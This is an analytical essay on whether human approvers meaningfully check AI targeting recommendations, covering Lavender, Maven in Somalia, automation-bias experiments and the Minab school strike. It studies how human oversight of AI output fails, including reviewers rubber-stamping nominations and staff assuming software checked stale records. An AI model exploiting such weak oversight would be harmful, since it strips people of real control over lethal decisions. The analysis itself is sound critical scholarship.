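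More time would not necessarily have led to more refusals. An officer in *NAZA* recalled hundreds of cases in which he knew a family was at home, with a television on or a baby crying, and cleared the bombing anyway. He explained that "the objective is to destroy". Abraham and Szor conclude that the killing of civilians was deliberate policy, which Israel denies. If the officer's account is accurate, his knowledge put him very close to the decision, and his responsibility was much more than nominal. That knowledge did not prevent the bombings because the orders did not treat a family's presence as a reason to stop.

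### Where the army sets the bar

Criticism of Lavender has partly shifted from the seconds officers spent on each name to the scores the system gave people. Ben Daniel writes that the system turned people in Gaza into "scores on a list" and let the officers who acted on the scores see themselves as technicians. Someone has to decide how high a score makes a person a target, and that decision can matter more than the time an officer spends on each name.

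Israeli intelligence reportedly knew that Lavender had a 10 per cent error rate. This probably means that a tenth of the people it marked were not militants, or about 3,700 out of 37,000. It can hardly mean that the software wrongly marked a tenth of Gaza's civilians, because that would be around 200,000 people, several times the number on the list.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a stricter cut-off had produced a list of 10,000 names, 3 per cent of them wrong. Then 300 people would have been wrongly marked instead of 3,700. If the army had kept the looser cut-off but its officers had checked thoroughly enough to catch half of the errors, 1,850 people would still have been wrongly marked, about six times as many as on the strict list with no checking. In this example, the choice of cut-off affects the number of errors much more than the time officers spend checking each name.

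The drawback of the strict list is that it omits more than 23,000 people whom the longer list had correctly identified as militants. An army could reasonably debate where to strike the balance, but the officer with 20 seconds has no say in it. Whoever chose the cut-off made that decision for all 37,000 people at once, like the officer who let old records into the general's list of 200 buildings.

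The army reportedly also decided in advance how many civilian deaths would be proportionate. According to the +972 report, as The Washington Times (2024) summarised it, the army authorised the killing of more than 100 civilians in pursuit of a senior Hamas official. An approver given such a limit only has to check whether the expected number of civilian deaths exceeds it. Nagel's assurance that a human being makes every decision about life and death would be equally true whether the limit was 100 or one.

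### Ukraine and Britain

Ukraine's best-known battlefield programs rely on a person to find the target. A scout types the coordinates of a Russian gun, for example, into Kropyva, an Android tablet app. The app sends them to the nearest artillery battery and helps with the ballistic calculations. Volunteers wrote Kropyva in 2014, and by one account more than 90% of Ukrainian gunners use it. GIS Arta shares enemy positions in a similar way. Some experts consider such programs ordinary software rather than AI.

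Other systems do more of the analysis. Griselda collects reports from satellites, drones, social networks and hacked databases, and Ukraine's digital minister said that information reaches its users 28 seconds after entering the system. That figure doesn't include the time anyone takes to decide. Delta, which the defence ministry built with NATO partners, puts such information on a map for commanders planning attacks. Palantir's software combines commercial satellite images, heat sensors and drone footage, and the company's chief executive has claimed it is responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. These descriptions come mainly from ministers, developers and the companies, and contain much more detail about the flow of information than about who approves a strike.

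Kropyva probably reduces the distance between the person who saw the target and the person who fires. The gunner still relies on coordinates, like the pilot in the case of building 137, but the scout saw the target minutes ago and may be able to say whether it has moved. Russia has a comparable motive for its Svod system, which merges drone and reconnaissance data for commanders and forward units. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, from the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, reports that analysts trace Svod partly to Russian officers' failure to decide in time under a highly centralised command.

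Britain is still building its equivalent. A 2025 government defence review promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, linking sensors to weapons. In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticised Britain's plans in November. The charity fears that they threaten human control and civilians, and it objects that the Ministry of Defence fails to record civilian harm. Without a count of civilian casualties, the ministry could not show that the new system had reduced them, even if it had.

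### Somalia before and after Maven

The most direct attempt to find out whether Maven spared civilians is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), from Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian harm in war. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, the American military introduced Maven in December 2017 at an air base in Somalia, where it had been fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group. Because the Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes the software assisted, Shabibi could not compare strikes with and without AI. *Maven's dawn* instead compares all the alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with all those in the two years after.

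Airwars recorded 64 strikes in Somalia before Project Maven and 153 after, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. About one strike in seven killed or injured civilians before Maven, and more than one in five did afterwards. Shabibi concluded that there is no evidence that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

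Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths in 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for about 19. Ben Daniel and Schwarz worry about this pattern, in which a force kills more people mainly by attacking more often. Finding more targets was one of Maven's aims, so the software may have contributed to the pattern.

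The higher toll per strike is weaker evidence. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers that small, the difference could easily be chance.

The rules for strikes also changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration relaxed those rules, let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and used more contractors. Any of these changes could have increased strikes and deaths without any software. Bot Mutiny says the figures do not establish that Maven caused the increase, and The Intercept, which published the study with Airwars, thinks a firm conclusion is nearly impossible while the Pentagon does not disclose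 which strikes used AI.

In Somalia, the authority to approve strikes moved to people of lower rank, and more civilians died. This does not show that junior approvers are more careless, since they were also working under looser rules. But it fits poorly with the view that distance in rank is the main danger, and it gives no support to the idea that moving the decision down the chain of command protects people by itself.

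The study also concerns an early version of the technology. According to Manson's book, the first models correctly detected objects less than 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. By 2024 the director of the American agency that manages Maven said its models matched or exceeded human performance. The study therefore cannot show whether today's Maven spares civilians. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians. That may be true, but the company's statement is not casualty data.

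Shabibi also describes an October 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of the surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed on a nearby road, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

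That commander was close to the strike in rank and in time, and had only one vehicle to consider. But nobody on the American side had been watching the vehicle before the software picked it out, so the commander had little evidence about who was inside.

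## Whether the person who approves still judges

Officials who say that software only recommends are relying on people such as the commander near Barisha to check for themselves before they agree. Since the 1990s, psychologists have been testing whether people still check when a computer has already given them an answer. They first tested pilots and students, and have only recently tested soldiers.

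### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants, produces two kinds of mistake. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no warning. The approval of building 137 had elements of both. The software listed a clinic as a barracks, and the general accepted the listing. The software also gave no warning that the record was six years old, and nobody raised this unprompted.

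*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes one of the best-known early experiments. Eighty student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do, and half had only the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that the aided students had a far lower response rate than the others.

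Such aids can still reduce errors overall if they are right often enough. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that warns about dangerous prescriptions. The software cut prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent when it was right and raised them by 86.6 per cent when it was wrong. When it failed to give an alert, participants also missed 28.7 per cent more errors than people without the software. If the first two effects did not depend on how often the software was right, it would reduce errors overall if it was right more than about 60 per cent of the time. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports a threshold of 70 to 75 per cent from other research.

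A targeting system that is right nine times in ten would exceed both figures. It could make a force more accurate overall even if the people checking it got worse at catching its mistakes.

### Why a better system gets less scrutiny

Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes to check a nomination properly. If the software is wrong one time in ten, a careful reviewer finds a mistake about every 50 minutes. If it is wrong one time in 200, the reviewer finds one about every 17 hours. Few people can check carefully for two working days to find one mistake, and a reviewer who approves every nomination without checking will still be right 199 times in 200.

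According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people are more likely to become complacent when a system is highly reliable. In one experiment, participants caught more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* adds that people cannot watch efficiently for rare, unpredictable events over many hours.

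Frequent warnings that mean nothing can have a similar effect. The Therac-25, the radiation machine in Elish's account, kept stopping with poorly explained error messages, and operators had to press P to proceed. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes how operators got used to restarting the machine dozens or hundreds of times a day. One restarted it several times without knowing that each restart delivered another overdose. An officer who sees a warning on every second target will probably learn to click past the warnings too.

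Better software can be worth having even if the people checking it pay less attention. Suppose that one version is wrong in 10 per cent of 1,000 nominations and that reviewers catch 80 per cent of the mistakes, so 20 get through. A later version is wrong in only 1 per cent of the same number, but the reviewers, who now rarely see a mistake, catch only 20 per cent of them, so eight get through. Civilians are safer with the later version, which supports the case for distant command. But the approver is now a much weaker safeguard, and would approve most of the wrong targets even if the software nominated more of them.

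### The Patriot and the Vincennes

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, trace this partly to how the Army used the system. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default. Critics said the training relied on rote drills when crews needed practice in judgment. The Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had also given crews reason to trust it.

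In some of the 2003 incidents, however, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed an attack on an aircraft the system had misidentified. The Patriot's manufacturer has described it as automated with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. An override helps only if the crew has a reason to use it. Breaking Defense quotes John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for 35 years, as writing that with a badly trained crew the system becomes "a de facto fully automated system".

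The Navy's Aegis system does much the same job, but the Navy taught its crews to put human decisions first. Several sailors help identify each radar contact, even when the system could do it alone. In July 1988, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported it as a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had been warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

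The crew overrode a system that was right, and researchers often treat this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject correct automated advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the crew rejected the system's output. But in the 2024 account by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the crew did not seem to recognise what the system showed. If that is right, distrust of the computer was perhaps less of a problem than the crew's expectation of an attack, which Ramos's platoon in Afghanistan shared. Training people to be sceptical of the machine would not have corrected that expectation, and might have made the problem worse.

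*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who must take their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies the aircraft better and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot remains responsible for the aircraft. The Navy can justify this rule because it has seen a great many launches and finds out within seconds whether each one has gone well. An army that bombs a building may not learn what was inside for months, if ever.

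### Nine countries and a picture of an aircraft

The largest test using a military scenario, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), involved 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten real rounds in which they had either 10 or 7 seconds and could not see all the features clearly.

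After each answer, most participants received advice and could change their minds. The advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice would be right.

People who knew least about AI changed their answer after getting its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a middling background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as an example of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. The pattern suggests that a short course on AI could make officers rely on it more. But the figures include switches to both right and wrong advice, so a low rate is not necessarily good.

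Among participants who had done badly in practice, those who knew little about AI went from a wrong answer to a right one in only about half of the switches that changed the outcome, which is no better than chance. Those who knew the most about AI did so in nearly 70 per cent.

Participants also relied on human advisers, and changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an AI when the experimenters described the adviser as well tested. Harder rounds made participants about four percentage points more likely to follow either kind of adviser. A general who accepts a target list from software without checking it may therefore do the same with one from a trusted colonel.

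### The cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To identify avoidable mistakes, they looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer from the picture and the guide.

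| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% (20) | 9.0% (143) |
| Did not switch when the advice was correct, share of all these rounds | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted rates are about twice as high mainly because they leave out the rounds in which the advice was right. The cadets made 20 mistakes in 516 rounds, but in roughly half of those rounds the advice was correct, so nobody could have made this mistake. Twenty mistakes in the remaining 258 or so is 7.8 per cent. The same calculation for the civilians gives 18 per cent. Adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI changes these figures only slightly.

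Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice, but their table does not really support that. They counted people as rejecting correct advice if they did not change their answer, and the totals appear to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice. The cadets had been right 77 per cent of the time in the practice rounds. If they were as accurate in the real rounds, about 200 of their 229 "rejections" came from cadets who had no reason to switch. The 44 per cent figure is therefore a poor measure of how much the cadets distrusted the software.

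The difference between cadets and civilians in following bad advice is more solid, though its cause is uncertain. The civilians had been right only 52 per cent of the time in practice, barely better than guessing, and someone who cannot identify an aircraft has good reason to take advice. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. But a person's background in AI did not predict who followed bad advice, which counts against the idea that West Point's teaching about AI made the difference. The civilians also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues, one of whom, Laura Resnick Samotin, works at West Point, accept that they cannot prove training was the cause.

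The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, although the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust, and it would be in an army that tested its systems honestly. The cadets in the experiment were relying on something like the certification that Filler warns commanders not to trust blindly.

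### Fifty wrong nominations

Suppose software produces 1,000 nominations and 50 are wrong. If reviewers followed wrong advice as often as the cadets did, at 8.3 per cent, they would approve about 4 of the 50. At the civilians' rate of 18.2 per cent, they would approve about 9. The unadjusted rate of 3.9 per cent would give about 2, which is too low.

Even 4 is probably too low, because the study counted only people who gave up a right answer. If a participant misidentified the aircraft and the software then made the same mistake, the study recorded no automation bias, but a headquarters would still approve the wrong target. Cadets who judged 77 per cent of the cases correctly by themselves would misjudge 11 or 12 of the 50 before they saw any advice, and adding the 4 makes about 16. For the civilians, the total would be about 33. These figures are rough and perhaps too low, since the practice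 rounds had no time limit and no hidden features.

The experiment also made it easier to reject the software's advice than it is in most headquarters. Participants had to record their own answer before they saw the advice, and the screen then reminded them of it. An analyst usually sees the nomination first and then checks the evidence. The analyst is therefore asking whether anything is wrong with calling the building a barracks, and it is easier to answer that with a quick no than to work out what the building is.

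The software in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, and a real system that inaccurate would not stay in use for long. A review that Kahn and colleagues quote found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short for participants to become as bored as they would several days into a bombing campaign.

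Kahn and colleagues did not study errors of omission. Participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answer, so the study could not show whether people stop looking when nothing prompts them. In the prescribing experiment, participants made somewhat more errors of omission than of commission, although the difference was statistically significant in only one of three conditions. Targeting has a similar problem. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI can narrow a commander's choices long before the commander is aware of having made one. A person can compare a recommended target with others on the screen but not with options the software left out.

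On the other hand, some features of the experiment may have made people perform worse than they would at work. An officer often has minutes rather than seconds, can ask a colleague, and knows that people may die. After identifying a target, the officer still has to decide whether to attack it. Shereshevsky (2026) points out in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and that armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons. An experiment in which every picture has a correct answer cannot measure that judgment.

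### Soldiers who distrusted the software

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross came closest to testing the people who use these systems. They built a replica of a real military targeting system and tried it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would do a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias. The gap in approval disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

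This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to a machine, but it does not show that they can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Someone who rejects more of the software's targets regardless of their merit will spare some civilians by luck and will also reject sound targets. The effect of the extra detail is ambiguous for the same reason. According to the abstract, it led to more thoughtful evaluation, but it might instead have made the software more persuasive.

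The result and the accounts of Israeli officers who described approving targets in 20 seconds could both be true, though they seem to conflict. The experiment measured what people were inclined to do when free to decide, while the officers described what they did under orders, with dozens of targets a day. Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction, arguing that if staff trust software more than they should because they are following the army's procedures, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote those procedures. Shereshevsky adds that the experiment is a single study with clear limits.

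In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had Australian officer cadets watch videos of a stranger approaching their colleagues and decide whether to fire in a shooting exercise. Some clips carried labels like those image-recognition software produces, and the labels were sometimes wrong. They made no significant difference to the decisions of the 54 cadets in the first round. The researchers thought the clips might have been too clear to need labels, so they darkened and blurred them and tested 27 others. The labels still made no significant difference, but with so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

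The cadets often made mistakes that the software did not cause. In one set of clips, the stranger produced either a rifle or a camera. When the stranger wore military clothing and the label was wrong, the modelled chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent for the rifle and only 32 per cent for the camera. The researchers blame the camera's unusual shape, so a person can ignore the software completely and still shoot a photographer.

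Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which officers who approve real strikes work through a long list containing a few mistakes. The Israeli participants were military personnel but may not approve strikes, and the American and Australian participants were cadets. Kahn and colleagues call for tests on mid-career and senior officers, who have more experience but trained before these tools existed.

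### What might keep the approver judging

Training is the remedy that armies mention most, and the West Point results are encouraging but don't prove that it works. The Patriot crews were also trained, but their training taught them to react fast and trust the system. What officers practise probably matters more than how long they train. The useful skill is finding the mistake in a plausible file, and general lessons about how AI works may not teach it.

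An *independent first judgment* means that analysts decide what a building is before they see the software's output. Every participant in the aircraft experiments did this, so those experiments cannot show how much it helps. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues offers some indirect support. It found that the best ways to reduce automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it themselves. An independent judgment is hard to arrange in practice because the software nominated every building on the list, so the analyst knows its answer before opening the folder. An army would have to mix in buildings that the software had not nominated and hide which were which. That takes time, but it could be done for a random sample of the list or for the oldest records.

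*Planted errors* are deliberate mistakes that supervisors add to the list to test whether reviewers notice them. Airport security staff are tested this way, with false images of weapons shown among the real luggage. Suppose 10 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and supervisors add 40 planted errors. A reviewer would then meet a mistake about once in 21 files instead of once in 100. In other tasks, people have caught more failures when a system was less reliable, which suggests that planted errors would keep reviewers more alert, but nobody appears to have tested this on target lists.

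Planting errors would also give armies an estimate they now lack of how many real errors reviewers miss. If the reviewers catch only 12 of the 40 planted errors, the commander can expect them to have missed about 7 of the 10 real ones, provided that the planted errors were as hard to spot, and could hold the list back. The risks are that reviewers who keep finding mistakes may start to reject good nominations as well, and that a planted target nobody removed could end up on a pilot's mission sheet.

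The evidence for *limits on workload* is stronger for shorter shifts than for easier tasks. People become less able to spot rare events when they watch for long periods. But the prescribing study found errors of omission at every level of task difficulty, and participants in the nine-country study relied on advice only a few points more in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined less time with worse pictures, so they can't isolate the effect of time. Reviewers still need a limit on the number of targets they handle, because no one can compare a photograph with a file in 20 seconds, but the limit does not guarantee that they will use the extra time to check.

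Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits would be more careful if they were told they would have to answer for their decisions. Imposing this accountability had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The feeling may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Either way, an order that names the general as the responsible officer may not change how closely the general reads the list of targets.

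The same pilots also tended to remember seeing signs they had expected but that had not been there. An officer who sincerely recalls checking a recent photograph of building 137 could therefore be mistaken.

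## Who answered for the Minab school strike and earlier mistakes

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American forces made much the same mistake as in the invented case of Building 137. They hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab that their records still listed as part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. In September a UN fact-finding mission found that the strike had killed at least 156 people, mostly children, according to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) from YAC News, an activist site that quotes the mission's report at length. Airwars had named 157 of the dead by July, 123 of them children, and Iranian state media reported 168 deaths soon after the strike.

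The US government has not published its own inquiry. Most of what outsiders know about the American side comes from officials who spoke anonymously, and they agree more about the outdated record than about AI's role.

### How the school stayed in the database

Satellite images from 2013 showed the school and the base as a single compound. Images from 2016 showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which drew on CNN's reporting. By 2018, brightly coloured walls and a football pitch were also visible, as the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). The school could be found without secret intelligence, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned it up, according to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI —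 are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

An American intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst knew more about the building than anyone else in the chain, but had no authority over the strike, which came seven years later. The analyst had done the job and had no obvious way to know that the note would not reach the commanders.

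The official database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The officials who run and fund the database are far from any single strike and could hardly have known about one building in Minab, but they had good reason to know that some entries were wrong.

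Reviewers examined the building several times, but none corrected its entry. The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. Imagery from about 2019 would already have shown the fence and, if CCTV's account is right, the football pitch. It may therefore have been recent enough to reveal the school, so its age may explain only part of the mistake. The reviewers may have been confirming the existing label rather than checking again what the building was.

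The no-strike list might have caught the error, but it was also out of date. In late 2022 Congress directed the Pentagon to set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose work included updating the list. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the center sharply and the updates stopped, according to Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press article printed in The Philadelphia Inquirer. A former Pentagon official told the AP that the bombing was a natural result of such cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

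That overstates the evidence. Bryant himself says the list was known to be out of date while he worked there, so the cuts stopped work to fix an existing problem. Nobody has shown that the office would have reached the Minab entry in time. The cuts may also have mattered because civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked their absence to the staff cuts, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Hegseth was about as far from the strike as the database officials were. He could not have known about the school, but before cutting the office he could have learned what it did.

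### The warnings that commanders bypassed

A US official told the AP that the target developers, who build the folders, did not know the building was a school. But the platform they worked on carried repeated warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date and needed rechecking. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, an article for CNN, that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

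If this is accurate, those commanders knew more than the general who approved building 137 after a briefing that gave no dates. They knew they were relying on records nobody had rechecked, though not that the building was a school. At the 7 per cent error rate assumed earlier for records more than five years old, a list with 50 such targets would contain at least one mistake about 97 times in 100. The commanders could not tell which target was wrong, but they could hold back all the targets with old records until someone had rechecked them.

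The account rests on anonymous sources, and Central Command did not respond when The New Arab asked about it. It is also unclear who the commanders were, whether they dismissed the warnings one at a time or all at once, and whether the person who gave final approval for the strike was among them. The approver's distance in rank, time and number of targets is therefore unknown, and the distance in knowledge is only partly known.

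Whether the commanders' excuse is good depends on how much time they had. Analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began, but the United States chose when to start the war. If comparing a new photograph with a target's file takes half an hour, rechecking all of the roughly 1,000 targets struck on the first day would take 500 hours, or ten hours for 50 analysts. Albergotti's sources say thousands of people prepare target lists.

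A defender of the commanders could reply that they were not entirely free to choose the date. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, and that chance may not have lasted. Minab is also about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz, so a naval base there was a plausible target for the first morning. This is a reason to attack the base early, but a much weaker reason to attack every building inside the old walls before checking what each one was for. The commanders could have held off on the school building for a day without losing the advantage of surprise against the supreme leader.

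Two later checks might have caught the mistake. One was vetting, an optional second opinion from intelligence agencies outside the command. Nobody has established whether Central Command asked for it, though a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. The other was a final review by people in the 24 to 48 hours before a planned strike. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally have sent the target for a closer computer comparison of old and new images. Without new images to compare, they had little reason to doubt the entry.

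The UN mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had not adequately verified it, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. American officials, by contrast, describe an old entry for a fixed site and mention no such intelligence. Both accounts could be true if a new report about the commander moved an old target up the list. In that case, somebody was thinking about this compound shortly before the attack, and the failure to check it again is harder to excuse.

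### The missile

News that bombs were falling on Tehran reached the school after about 9:40 that morning. Teachers phoned parents to come and collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. The mission places the strike between 10:30 and 11:30. One father told a Minab resident that he had left with his son ten minutes before the explosions and that two young relatives had stayed behind to wait for their own father.

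The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires from ships and submarines. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the damage did not come from a stray missile or a hit on the base next door. It counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. Two missiles hit the school a short time apart, the first downstairs and the second upstairs, where children had gone. The second killed many of them.

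The launch crew, like the pilot in the invented case, were nearest to the strike in time and rank but probably knew little beyond the coordinates. A camera over the compound that morning might have shown children in the yard, but no published account mentions anyone watching.

### Whether AI was to blame

In the first days after the strike, many critics blamed AI. In March, Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign instead blamed human analysts. They said the analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to enter this information in the database. They also said the site probably came from a list that Central Command had built over decades. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can search far more information than a human staff can.

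Bloomberg's September account of the unreleased inquiry gave AI a larger role. People involved in the review said that the Maven Smart System had recommended the site as a target for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted the system's recommendations too much. According to CCTV's summary of the American reports, some of these staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the underlying intelligence. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it.

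The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. The database entry that wrongly identified the school as a naval base was years older than Maven's use in this war, so software did not create the error. Staff working by hand from the same database might well have nominated the same building. The September account adds a possible error of omission, in which staff relied on a warning that did not come. This does not quite fit CNN's report that there were warnings. Perhaps the target-development platform displayed them and Maven's recommendations did not, or different people saw them. The inquiry could presumably settle this.

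If the staff thought Maven was checking the age of records, and Palantir thought that was the military's job, then nobody was checking. This is a more ordinary problem than the responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe, which arises when software is too complicated for anyone to predict. Someone could have asked what Maven checked and told the staff, and on Filler's view of command that duty belonged to the officers who chose to use Maven.

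Speed may also have contributed, since Bloomberg reported that Maven cut work on a target list from hours to minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that when software does so much of the work of combining intelligence, a flaw in its design can have outsized effects.

In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. Hardly anyone disputes this, and Pentagon officials say the same about every strike. But the claim doesn't settle whether that person had any reason to refuse.

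### An inquiry that stays with the command

Officials quoted by CCTV said some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the Minab school strike. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of the damage assessment, which indicated that the strike was American and had relied on old intelligence.

A third stage normally follows, in which Defense Intelligence Agency analysts review all the relevant images and reports. As of early July nobody had ordered it, and Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a strike of such importance. A US official said the case clearly needed an independent investigation, which was meant to replace the third stage. One of Cohen's sources replied that both could have gone ahead together.

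The sources suspected another motive. In 2025 the same agency's third-stage assessment of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's claim that they had "obliterated" the programme. The White House and Hegseth were angry, and General Jeffrey Kruse, the agency's director, later lost his job. An officer deciding whether to order a thorough review of Minab would have known about that. No one is known to have lost a post over the school strike.

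In March the Pentagon announced the independent investigation and gave it to a general it has not named, from outside Central Command. The general submitted a report in April to Central Command, which had commissioned it and had also run the strikes. It has held the report since, and the US official told Cohen that the command needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That may be true, since the entry, the note and the database all predate the war. But the age of the failures is also a reason to publish early, because the same database was supplying targets for ongoing strikes. Cohen's sources said only a handful of officers could see what the interviews had revealed, although that information might have helped other commanders avoid a repeat.

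The people at the top of the chain of command said little in public. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In late June Trump said he had not read the report and did not think the United States had carried out the strike. In July he told Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but he did not think a conclusive report could exist. Hegseth said the findings would come out when the time was right.

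Members of Congress have repeatedly asked the Pentagon to release its findings on the strike. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported one such demand on 13 July in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Around that time, about two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's Armed Services and Intelligence committees, told the AP that he expected a full report. On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date by the 26th. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections of 3 November. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the findings were still unpublished.

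By then, nearly nine months had passed without any public report that the military had disciplined anyone for the strike. It may have done so privately or may be waiting for the inquiry to close, but it has not explained the strike to Congress, which could impose consequences.

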